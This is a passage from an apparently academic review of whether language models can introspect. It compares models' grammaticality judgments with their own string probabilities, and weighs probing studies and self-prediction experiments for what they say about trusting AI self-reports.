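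Closed models pose a more basic problem because outside researchers can ask them which sentence is better but usually can't obtain the log probabilities needed for ΔDirect. Researchers could still compare a closed model's answers with the probabilities of open models, but they couldn't make the most important comparison, which is with the closed model's own probabilities.

In principle, she could estimate the probabilities by having the model continue a text many times and counting the results. This works for common continuations but is impractical for rare ones. A word with a probability of 0.000003 would turn up about three times in a million attempts. The earlier sentence about the keys, with a log probability of −30.2, would turn up about once in 13 trillion attempts.

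She would also need a suitable control, such as a version of the same model from a different stage of training. Developers may keep several of these versions, but outsiders rarely get access to them. Developers have both the probabilities and the earlier versions, so they could run the full test on their own models.

Outsiders can test closed models on states they can control or observe, as Song, Lederman and colleagues did with temperature. Such tests can show whether a closed model has privileged access to something, but not whether its grammaticality judgments draw on its string probabilities.

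## If not their own probabilities, what do models' grammaticality judgments draw on?

The largest models in Song, Mahowald and Hu's grammar experiment chose the right sentence in about nine out of ten pairs when asked, but their answers matched their own probabilities only weakly, so much of what makes the answers correct must come from something other than those probabilities. The models may have an internal signal of grammaticality separate from string probability, and two studies from 2026 found something like this in models' activations. They may also answer from facts about grammar learned from their training text. Nobody has yet shown which of these a model uses when it answers.

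### Why a good judge would not report string probability

Even a competent judge of grammar would show some of this mismatch between judgments and probabilities. In the framework of Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, while a grammaticality judgment should depend only on the grammar.

In their example about the moon, we can assume that people write about one moon 10,000 times as often as about several, and that any particular error occurs once in 1,000 sentences (both figures are invented). "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". If the message about several moons has probability p, then "The moons emerge" has a probability of about p, and "The moon emerge" has a probability of about (10,000p + p)/1,000, or roughly 10p. A model that has learned the statistics of English well should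 therefore assign the ungrammatical sentence about ten times the probability of the grammatical one. It should still choose "The moons emerge" if a user asks which is better English.

Length causes a similar problem. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a trillion. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most a trillion strings can be at least that probable. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than this one. Researchers can divide the log probability by the number of tokens, or subtract a term for how common each word is, but these corrections helped only a little when Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that weren't in matched pairs.

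The influence of the message is visible in real data. Across large sets of minimal pairs in English and Chinese, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated. The correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning, as one would expect if the shared message produces it.

Comparing the two sentences removes most of this influence, but rarely all of it. For a given pair, we can write ΔDirect as e + d, where e is the cost of the grammatical error and d is whatever difference in message or wording remains. A perfect judge of grammar would respond to e and ignore d. If e and d are unrelated and the judge's preferences are proportional to e, their correlation with ΔDirect is:

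r = √(Var(e) / (Var(e) + Var(d)))

If d has three times the standard deviation of e, r is √(1/10), or about 0.32, even though the judge makes no mistakes. (This simplified calculation is not from the study.) On the pairs that models disagree about, d is probably large, because disagreement is most likely when a difference in wording nearly cancels the effect of the error.

A weak match with string probability is therefore compatible with good judgments. It doesn't explain how a model arrives at them.

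### Reading grammaticality from a model's activations

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the sentence from these numbers. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain information about that property.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* applies this method to six base models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and made damaged versions by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample and judged about 94% of the damaged sentences unacceptable.

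The probe receives the activations h from one layer at the last token of a sentence, which is usually the full stop. It multiplies them by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability:

P(grammatical) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts w and b so that the original sentences score high and the damaged ones score low. The probe can learn little about specific rules, such as subject–verb agreement, from such crude damage. If it then does well on real tests of grammar, it is probably relying mostly on what the language model had already learned.

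The researchers compared the probe with log probability divided by sentence length. The table shows approximate ranges across the six models. As before, a separation score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, consists of single sentences, each with a label.

| Test | Log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right sentence chosen, BLiMP pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
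| Separation of unpaired sentences, BLiMP | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Separation of unpaired sentences, CoLA | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Separation of unpaired sentences, SyntaxGym | 0.52–0.53 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe's advantage over log probability depended on the kind of grammar. On subject–verb agreement, the probe chose the grammatical sentence in 88% to 97% of pairs, compared with 79% to 88% for log probability. But log probability did better in every model on pronouns such as "themselves" and on sentences that leave out a repeated word. Although the probe was trained only on English, it matched or beat log probability at distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six other languages when the sentences were not paired.

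Probe scores and log probabilities had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and the test. Adding the log probability to the probe as an extra input brought no consistent improvement. The probe was also much worse than log probability at telling a plausible sentence, such as "The actor won the award", from a less plausible one, such as "The actor won the battle". It therefore seems to respond to something closer to grammar than string probability is. (These correlations compare single sentences, so they can't be set directly beside the correlations between ΔMeta and ΔDirect.)

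The researchers also trained a probe to predict the length-adjusted log probability itself, and it accounted for 51% to 73% of the variation. A model's activations at the end of a sentence therefore still contain a good deal of information about the probability the model assigned to it. If models fail to report this probability, it is probably not because the information has disappeared.

### Setting probability against grammaticality

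Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than their ungrammatical counterparts, so a probe meant to detect grammaticality might detect probability instead. Li and Kim (2026) tested this in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, using 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

Their probe is simpler still. They average the activations of the grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and take the difference:

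θ = μ₁ − μ₀

Once all activations are shifted so that their overall average is zero, the probe classifies a sentence with activations x as grammatical if θ·x is positive. Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, with averages of (1, 0.2) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.2) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (2, 0.4). A new sentence at (0.5, −1) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.6, so it is classified as grammatical.

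For the main test, Li and Kim fitted new probes to samples that reversed the usual link between grammar and probability. The grammatical sentences came from the least probable fifth of the available sentences, and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would learn to call improbable sentences grammatical and would do badly on ordinary test sentences. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, and in some models it rose. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that worked when fitted to an ordinary sample also worked when fitted to a reversed one.

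Li and Kim also checked whether the probes were picking up other things that make a sentence sound odd, such as an implausible meaning. They found some overlap, with probes for grammar working on about 11% of the tests for such properties, compared with about 56% of the tests for grammar. When they removed the part of θ that grammar shared with these other properties, the probes still worked almost as well as before.

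The signal was clearest in larger models. Li and Kim fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 sentence patterns. It succeeded on 13% of the patterns for the smallest model and on 94% for Qwen3 14B. On minimal pairs, the probe was up to 13.4 percentage points less accurate than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points more accurate in large ones.

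This result is less favourable than the other study's, where the probe did better in all six models. The difference may come from the method, since Li and Kim always used the final layer and a deliberately simple probe, while the other researchers looked for the best layer. Both studies found a signal of grammaticality that can't be reduced to string probability.

### Readable, but perhaps unused

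A researcher may be able to read information from a model's activations that the model never uses. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found an example in steering vectors, which are sets of activations that researchers extract from a model and can use to influence its output. These vectors contain information about verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. Editing that information changed the model's preferences between structures. The vectors also contained error signals that could have helped the model adapt to examples in its prompt, but these signals had no causal effect on its output.

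The same could be true of the grammaticality signal. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* includes a small comparison with prompting, in which each model saw a few solved examples and then said whether a sentence was grammatical. The probe was more accurate than the models' answers for every model and every test set. So, at least in these models, the answers did not make full use of the information in the activations. However, the models were all base models, and the two smallest answered the BLiMP questions almost at random, so they may have had trouble with the task.

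To find out whether an answer depends on a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the answer changes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* for judgments about generalizations rather than grammaticality. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. The researchers identified several factors that might affect how models rate such statements, including how common a property is. When they shifted the activations of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along the direction for each factor, the ratings changed as expected for that factor.

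Neither probing study tried a similar experiment for grammar, but one would be possible. A researcher could ask a model whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" is grammatical, shift its activations at the end of the sentence towards the grammatical side, and see whether its answer changes from "no" to "yes". A change would be good evidence that the answer depends on the signal.

Abassy and colleagues also found that acceptability ratings depended most on whether the model judged the statement true. Their sentences were all grammatical, so a model had to use some other standard. But the result suggests that asking whether a sentence is "acceptable" can lead a model to consider things that have little to do with grammar.

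Models that write out their reasoning may lose track of grammar in another way. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that they often begin by paraphrasing the sentences, and that the paraphrase hides the detail that matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had to choose between these two:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

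The first sentence is grammatical because "only" applies to the main clause, so "ever" can appear there. In the second, "only" is inside the description of the popsicle, so it doesn't allow "ever" in the main clause. Claude chose the second. A paraphrase of roughly what the writer meant would correct the error, so the model would have no error to detect.

### Different methods, different mistakes

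If answers and probabilities draw on different information, they should also tend to go wrong in different places. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine methods on all 67,000 BLiMP pairs. In one of the best, they asked about each sentence separately and chose the one with the higher score:

P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

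With the instruct version of Llama 3 70B, this method was right for 88.9% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for plain string probability. With the base version, it was right for 73.6%, compared with 79.6% for string probability. So the advantage of asking can depend on whether a model was trained to follow instructions, although the base version of another model, Qwen2, did very well on the yes-or-no questions.

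Ide and colleagues also improved direct measurement by preceding each sentence with a line declaring it grammatically acceptable, then calculating the probability of the whole text. This raised the accuracy of base Llama 3 from 79.6% to 84.4%.

Their two best methods, the yes-or-no questions and the probabilities with the added line, did well on different grammatical phenomena, and the yes-or-no questions were less affected by differences in sentence length. Combining the two methods was more accurate than using either alone. Combining two noisy measurements of the same thing would also improve accuracy, but it wouldn't explain why the methods had different strengths. Both methods struggled with pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence has the same words in a different order, so they probably draw on some of the same information.

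Pasternak's study of emphasis provides a more striking case, since a few larger models did far better when prompted. In its 282 pairs, the context decides where the emphasis belongs. Some pairs are answers to questions, and others use contrasts or words such as "only", "too" and "usually". For example, if Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, and gave nothing else to anyone, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

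A model might score well by learning which words usually carry emphasis, without considering the context. To check for this, Pasternak reran every item without the context. Larger models still scored slightly above chance, but far below their scores with the context. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, did better with the two-sentence prompts than under direct measurement on all six item types.

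The follow-up experiment with random symbols used ten invented markers. Each put three to five symbols before the emphasised word and their mirror image after it, as in "Lucy only %:#swam#:% yesterday". No model can have seen much text like this.

All 17 models still beat chance when their probabilities were measured directly, so what they had learned about emphasis goes beyond the usual typography. But the two-sentence prompts lost less accuracy, and they significantly outperformed probabilities in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five in the first experiment. Probabilities often started with higher accuracy, but they still lost more after Pasternak adjusted for each method's earlier score (p < 0.001). The yes-or-no prompts, already the weakest method, fell to around chance.

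The two studies conflict on this last point, since Ide and colleagues got better results from yes-or-no questions than from a choice between two sentences. The order of the options probably explains part of the difference. Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order, so any general preference for "A" or "B" lowered the models' accuracy. Pasternak avoided this by using both orders. The two studies also used different models and material.

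The study covers only one phenomenon, emphasis, and Pasternak wrote the items by hand. It is good evidence that answers can draw on something that string probability obscures. But it concerns what fits a context, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for errors like the one in the sentence about the keys.

### Learned facts or comprehension

Pasternak describes two possible explanations for accurate judgments that don't come from introspection. One is that a model answers from learned facts about grammar, much as someone might know a bread recipe. On this view, prompts test the wrong kind of knowledge, and string probabilities are a better guide to what a model has learned about language.

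The other explanation is that prompts test something like comprehension and probabilities test something like production. A language model has to interpret its input and generate a continuation, and it doesn't have to use the same knowledge for both. Pasternak prefers to treat the two abilities as equally important, but admits that the terms make models sound more human than they are.

This distinction is less clear for a language model than for a person, because the model also reads the sentence during direct measurement, one token at a time. The main difference is timing. The model predicts the probability of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" before it reads the verb. By the time it answers a question about the sentence, it has read the verb and can also use the activations it computed afterwards.

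Li and Kim's results fit this explanation. They found a signal at the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical and again at the end of the sentence, but not at the token before the error. The signal appears too late to have determined that word's probability, but early enough to affect an answer. It could be how comprehension informs the models' judgments, although only an experiment that changes the signal could show that models use it.

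The invented markers are also slight evidence of comprehension, because no grammar book describes them. But a model could have learned a general rule, such as "emphasise the part that answers the question", and applied it to whatever word stood out.

A better test would use sentences on which grammar books and ordinary usage disagree. Many people write "There's two problems with this plan", while traditional grammars require "There are". If a model's answers followed the books even where its probabilities and the signal in its activations followed usage, that would suggest the answers draw on learned facts. Researchers could also use patterns that linguists first described after the model's training ended. Models may well draw on textbook rules for some judgments and comprehension for others.

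Neither account requires privileged access, since a second model with similar training could give the same answers. Both therefore fit Song, Mahowald and Hu's negative result.

### What linguists can infer from asking a model

When a model answers correctly, and the researcher has ruled out guessing and a preference for one option, the model can evidently tell the sentences apart, whether or not it introspects. It may still make the error in its own writing.

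Wrong answers are harder to interpret because the demands of the task may have caused them. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues argue that researchers should design a test to suit the system they are testing, so they prefer minimal pairs to direct questions. Their argument is strongest for small models and base models.

The results on emphasis are a reason to ask large instruct models for judgments as well as measuring their probabilities, especially for sentences that models rarely write. Pasternak suggests testing whether asking has the same advantage with nonstandard dialects, offensive language, grammatical nonsense and obviously false statements. With open models, linguists can also examine the activations. Li and Kim warn that probabilities alone may underestimate how well a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and that probabilities and activations are best at detecting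 different phenomena.

The choice of method matters most in the debate about whether a learner could acquire grammar from ordinary text alone. A model's correct answer to a question about grammar is weak evidence that it could, because most models' training text includes grammar lessons and linguistics papers. Li and Kim point out that it may even include the paper that introduced BLiMP. They avoided chat models for this reason, but base models learn from such text too. They therefore propose repeating their work on a model whose training text has been carefully screened to remove it. Such a model might not understand a question about grammar, so linguists would have to rely on its probabilities and activations.

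## Do models predict their own behaviour better than other models do in other tests?

In several tests, models have predicted their own short answers better than other models did, and in one study they did so without special training. But the other models in these tests were mostly quite different from the ones they were predicting, whereas Song, Mahowald and Hu also used near-copies, so the positive and negative results can both be right.

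### Training a model on its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. An ordinary question might be "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". In the hypothetical version, the model is shown this question and has to predict the second character of the answer it would give. If the model answers the ordinary question with "Togo" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "o".

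The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and reply to the quoted question. Other properties included the first word of the answer, whether a number was even, and whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on about 30,000 such questions each, with the correct answers taken from each model's own behaviour. They trained the models on six kinds of task and tested them on six others. A model trained to predict its answers about countries and Wikipedia sentences was tested on animals and stories, but the properties it had to predict stayed the same.

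On the new tasks, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Some of the improvement may have little to do with self-knowledge, because the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted each refusal as an error.

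### An outsider with the same record

A model could improve in this way just by learning patterns in the examples, for instance that it often names the same few animals. To control for this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Both models could learn whatever the record contained, but only the first could also draw on its own internal states.

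| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 36.2% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. In a further analysis in the same study, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour was about 35%, so Llama's advantage may be closer to 13 points than to 17. GPT-4o's accuracy barely rose with more training, from 34.7% after 5,000 examples to 35.1% after 30,000, so it was not held back by having too few examples.

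Greater general ability can't explain these results either, because GPT-4o and Llama were each better at predicting their own behaviour than the other model was at predicting it.

In one of their tests, the researchers came close to asking models about probabilities. They had each model answer the same prompt 20 times, with some randomness, to see how often each answer came up. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A model with accurate information about its own tendencies would predict "a" and "e" with those same probabilities.

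On this property, Llama's predictions about itself were off by 8.7 percentage points on average after training, compared with 21.3 when the predictor and the target were different models. This is surprising because the training examples contained only the model's most likely answer to each prompt, not how likely the alternatives were. But the result did not hold for every property. On questions about ethical choices, the average error was 25.3 points when Llama predicted itself and 19.5 when the predictor and the target were different models.

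### Changing the model's behaviour

If a trained model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should go out of date when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among the examples. This training also changed GPT-4o's answers to some other prompts, and the researchers tested its predictions on those prompts.

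The predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. For GPT-4 the figures were 33.6% and 12.2%, and GPT-3.5 showed a weaker effect.

The size of the effect depends on the property. For ethical choices, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 76% of the time and the old behaviour 24%. The question has only two possible answers, and the answer had changed on every prompt in the test, so the two figures add up to 100% and guessing would match the new behaviour half the time. For the first word, which is harder to predict, the figures were 43.6% and 22.5%.

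The experiment is good evidence against a fixed, memorised self-description. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because it did not test whether another model could predict the changed behaviour. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way, which is plausible for a very different model but not for a near-copy. They also found that a model tended to lose its ability to predict itself when they used more than 1,000 examples to change its behaviour.

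### Where the advantage disappeared

The models struggled to predict properties of their longer answers. Most did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked whether they would write a positive film review, what they would name a story's main character, or how long a reply would be. They predicted these properties too poorly for the researchers to test whether they had an advantage over other models.

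In another test, Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. It learned to predict whether it would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's response correctly 76.5% of the time.

*Would this change your answer?* reports a similar result for questions about how a change to the prompt would affect a model's answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model was as good at predicting the other model as that model was at predicting itself.

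Training on self-prediction also did little to improve general self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after self-prediction training and 0.49 after training on similar tasks without self-prediction. The exception was a task about predicting tokens, which is very close to what the model had practised. Self-prediction training raised the score on that task from 0.26 to 0.41.

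### Unequal starting points

Song, Mahowald and Hu object that Binder and colleagues gave Llama and GPT-4o the same fine-tuning data but did not control for how much the two models already differed. Llama's behaviour comes from trillions of tokens of training text, and GPT-4o can learn only part of it from 30,000 examples. After the same fine-tuning, a version of Llama trained from a different random seed might predict Llama's behaviour just as well as Llama itself does.

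Training the models in both directions does not answer this objection, because each model resembles itself more than it resembles the other. *Looking Inward* defines introspection more strictly than it tests it. The definition requires that a stronger model could not report the same fact even with all of the first model's training data. Binder and colleagues assumed that examples of the first model's behaviour would work about as well as that data. A second model trained on all the same data would be much more like a seed variant of the first.

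Their results include some comparisons between closely related models. They checked every model's predictions against every other model's behaviour, much as Song, Mahowald and Hu later did with answers and probabilities. The trained Llama's predictions matched its own behaviour 49% of the time and the original, untrained Llama's behaviour equally often, so there was no same-model effect in that case. The trained GPT-4o's predictions matched its own behaviour 50% of the time and the original GPT-4o's only 40%. This difference could be a same-model effect, or training could have made the trained version's answers easier to predict.

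The other objection is that the models needed training before they showed much self-knowledge. Without it, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. So even if the trained models have privileged access, an ordinary chatbot may not.

### Predicting a word without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* does without this training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and the one closest to word prediction uses 200 creative-writing prompts. The model has to name the word that will appear at a given position in its answer, and it scores only if the word matches exactly. (The instructions in the appendix cover the first three positions, although the main text mentions positions up to the tenth.)

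The ten models tested got between 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) and 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the words right, and GPT-4o got 55.8%. These figures are hard to interpret because each combines all the positions. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o could predict its first word 41.5% of the time even before training, but its third word only 7.4% of the time. A model could also do fairly well by guessing common opening words such as "The".

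The advantage mentioned earlier over other models is for all four tasks combined, so it doesn't show an advantage for words alone. In the other three tasks, a model predicts its choice in an ethical dilemma after written reasoning, identifies which version of a question led to one of its answers, or guesses a word from clues it wrote itself.

The researchers chose tasks on which models give different answers, so that general knowledge would not be enough to predict them. This is a reasonable way to rule out shared knowledge, but it also makes other models worse predictors. Some of the models are related, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, but none are near-copies, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

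Researchers also tested whether ordinary training could produce self-prediction as a by-product. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to use a particular label as the first or second word of its answer to each of 500 questions. They generated 50 labels at random, so nothing in a question indicated which label belonged to it. They then asked the model questions that had not appeared in its training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model predicted its labels better than before.

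This shows that learning to give an answer can also enable a model to say what the answer would be. It may help explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour. But it doesn't test privileged access, because a second model trained on the same 500 questions would have learned the same labels. Either model could predict the answers simply by associating each question with its label.

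### Starting the answer silently

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by beginning to work it out internally, which they call self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". Before writing anything, it would compute its likely next word, "Fuji", and then, in later layers, pick out the second letter, "u", as its reply.

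*Me, Myself, and π* tries to exclude self-simulation by forbidding written reasoning, but this excludes only written self-simulation. A model can still compute its first word without writing out any reasoning, since it computes a next word at every step.

The pattern of successes fits this explanation. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its first word 63.2% of the time, but its third word only 8.8% of the time. For Llama, the figures were 67.3% and 6.2%. When a model writes normally, it produces the first word, reads it back and then computes the second. To predict the third word, it would have to go through these steps without writing anything down. Predicting the tone of a whole film review would take many more steps. However, third words may also vary more than first words, which would make them harder to predict by any method.

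When each model had learned to predict the other, its predictions still matched its own behaviour more often than the other model's. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time. Llama's predictions of GPT-4o matched GPT-4o's behaviour 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time. This is what one would expect if each model still tended to start its own answer and report on that.

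The wording may have encouraged this, because the questions addressed the outsider as "you" even when the right answer came from another model. Binder and colleagues doubted that the wording would matter after tens of thousands of examples. If it did, it handicapped the outsiders and made the advantage of self-prediction look larger than it is.

None of this shows directly what happens inside the models. *Me, Myself, and π* analyses the internal workings of Qwen3-32B, but only for ethical dilemmas, so it doesn't tell us how a model predicts its next word. When the model predicted the choice it would make after reasoning, one of its layers drew on a wider range of words in the prompt than when it simply chose. Copying this pattern into the run where it simply chose accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers.

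Whether self-simulation counts as privileged access depends on what an outsider is allowed to do to predict the model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how a model must arrive at a correct report, so silent self-simulation qualifies if other models can't match it. A self-simulating model could also pass the kind of test that Song, Lederman and colleagues ran on temperature.

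But their definition also requires the model to be more reliable than any outsider with the same amount of computation. Anyone who can run the model could ask it the ordinary question and read the first word of its answer. This would take about as much computation as asking the model for a prediction, and it would be more accurate. By that standard, silently starting an answer gives the model no privilege over a person with a copy of it.

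Silently continuing the sentence about Mount Fuji would also not be introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, because a model can do this without representing anything about itself.

### Private information about correctness

Ashuach and colleagues looked for privileged information without asking models about themselves. They used activations recorded at the end of a question to train classifiers that predicted whether a model would answer it correctly. If the model's own activations gave better predictions than another model's, they would contain information that the other model lacked.

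One study tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. On the full sets, classifiers that predicted whether a model would answer correctly did not consistently do better with that model's own activations than with another model's. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical problems, so a classifier could predict Llama's correctness well by detecting whether Gemma would answer correctly.

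The researchers then tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the score from the other model's activations and a perfect score. When they added the larger Qwen3 32B, the advantage was significant in nine of twelve combinations. On mathematics questions, there was still no consistent advantage.

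Ashuach and colleagues suggest that factual questions depend on what a particular model has memorised, whereas any model can assess the difficulty of a mathematical problem by reading it. On factual questions, the advantage was absent in the earliest layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving memorised facts.

However, the selection of questions disadvantages the outsider. Suppose a classifier has learned that Llama is usually right when Gemma is. This rule always fails on the disputed questions, because Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right. The outsider's score can therefore fall below chance even if Llama's own activations are uninformative about these questions.

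The reported figures suggest that this happened in some cases. They imply that, averaged over layers, Llama's own activations scored about 0.50 on disputed TriviaQA questions and the best outsider scored about 0.49, on a separation scale where 0.5 is chance. At the best layers, the scores were about 0.53 and 0.50. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone should have lowered both scores equally, but a misleading signal would also lower the outsider's score more than Llama's.

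The results still suggest that models have some private information, since the outside model's predictions can go wrong in this way only if its activations reflect its own knowledge. But like the grammaticality probes, the results don't show that a model uses this information or can report it.

### How the tests compare

Two other studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about models' knowledge of their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. A model's explanations of its own behaviour helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. This could partly be because some models have access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't produce such reasoning. Another possible explanation is that models from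 other families are less similar to the model being explained.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. When they could read a record of their past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the actual rates. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28. The models did no better with their own record than with another model's.

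| Study | What is predicted | Training for the task | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | A model's preference between two sentences or words | None | Other models, including seed variants | No advantage beyond similarity |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of a model's short answers | Fine-tuning on its own behaviour | A different model with the same training examples | Clear advantage for three of four models, but not on every task |
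| *Would this change your answer?* | Effects of changing the prompt | Fine-tuning on its own behaviour | A different model with the same training examples | No advantage |
| *Me, Myself, and π* | A model's words, choices and prompts | None | Other models | Advantage across four tasks combined |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether a model's answer is correct | Only the classifiers are trained | Classifiers that read other models' activations | Small advantage on disputed factual questions, none in mathematics |
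| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | A model's behaviour, with the help of explanations | None | Explanations by models from other families | Advantage |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | How often a model behaves in a certain way | None | Claude Sonnet 4 with the same record | The outsider does better |

None of the positive results comes from a test with seed variants. That alone doesn't explain why only some studies found an advantage, because others found none even over quite different models. What a model is asked to predict also seems to matter. The clearest advantage was in Binder and colleagues' experiment, where the answers to be predicted were only about a word long, so a model could start to produce them internally without writing them out.

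Starting an answer silently would help much less in Song, Mahowald and Hu's experiments. After the random words ending in "baryta", a model's own next word would probably be neither "inadmissible" nor "savours", so knowing it would not reveal which of the two the model gives a higher probability. On ordinary text, the model's next word would often be the right one, but other models would predict the same word. For grammar, the model would have to compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, which it could not do from a single next word.

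A model could therefore be unusually good at predicting its own first word and still be unable to report its preference between two sentences. The main evidence that models can predict more than their most likely answer comes from the test with repeated answers, where trained models also reported something about the probabilities of their less likely answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train models in this way, so their result does not show whether models could learn to report the probabilities of words and sentences.

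## What do these failures imply for AI self-knowledge in general?

People, including developers, also ask chatbots what they want, whether they are suffering and why they gave a certain answer. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) observes that evaluations in model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, rely mainly on self-reports. It cites the negative result on language alongside earlier evidence that such reports are unreliable. The language result weakens the idea that models have general access to their own states. A model could still have access to some states and not others, and experiments with altered activations suggest that some models do.

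### From probabilities to goals and feelings

The argument for distrusting models' self-reports is that if a model can't report its own next-token probabilities, it seems unlikely to do better with goals or feelings. It computes those probabilities at every step, is trained to make them good, and can have its reports of them checked exactly. But nobody knows whether a model has goals or feelings, or what in the network they would consist of.

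Training rewards a model for assigning good probabilities, not for describing them. Similarly, people can report a headache but not how their visual system works out distances, which it does constantly. So how basic a quantity is to a system may tell us little about whether the system can report it. A model might have access to a quantity only if that access helped it during training. For example, a chatbot trained to admit ignorance will do this better if it has some information about what it knows.

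Reward can't be the whole explanation, though. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. Each character gives the attributes random weights, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The training examples contained only the choices, not the weights.

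In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model what the weights were and compared its answers with the weights that its choices implied. Early in training, the implied weights correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the model's reports correlated at only 0.25 with the implied weights. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to act on the preferences well before it could state them, and it became able to state them even though no example had rewarded this.

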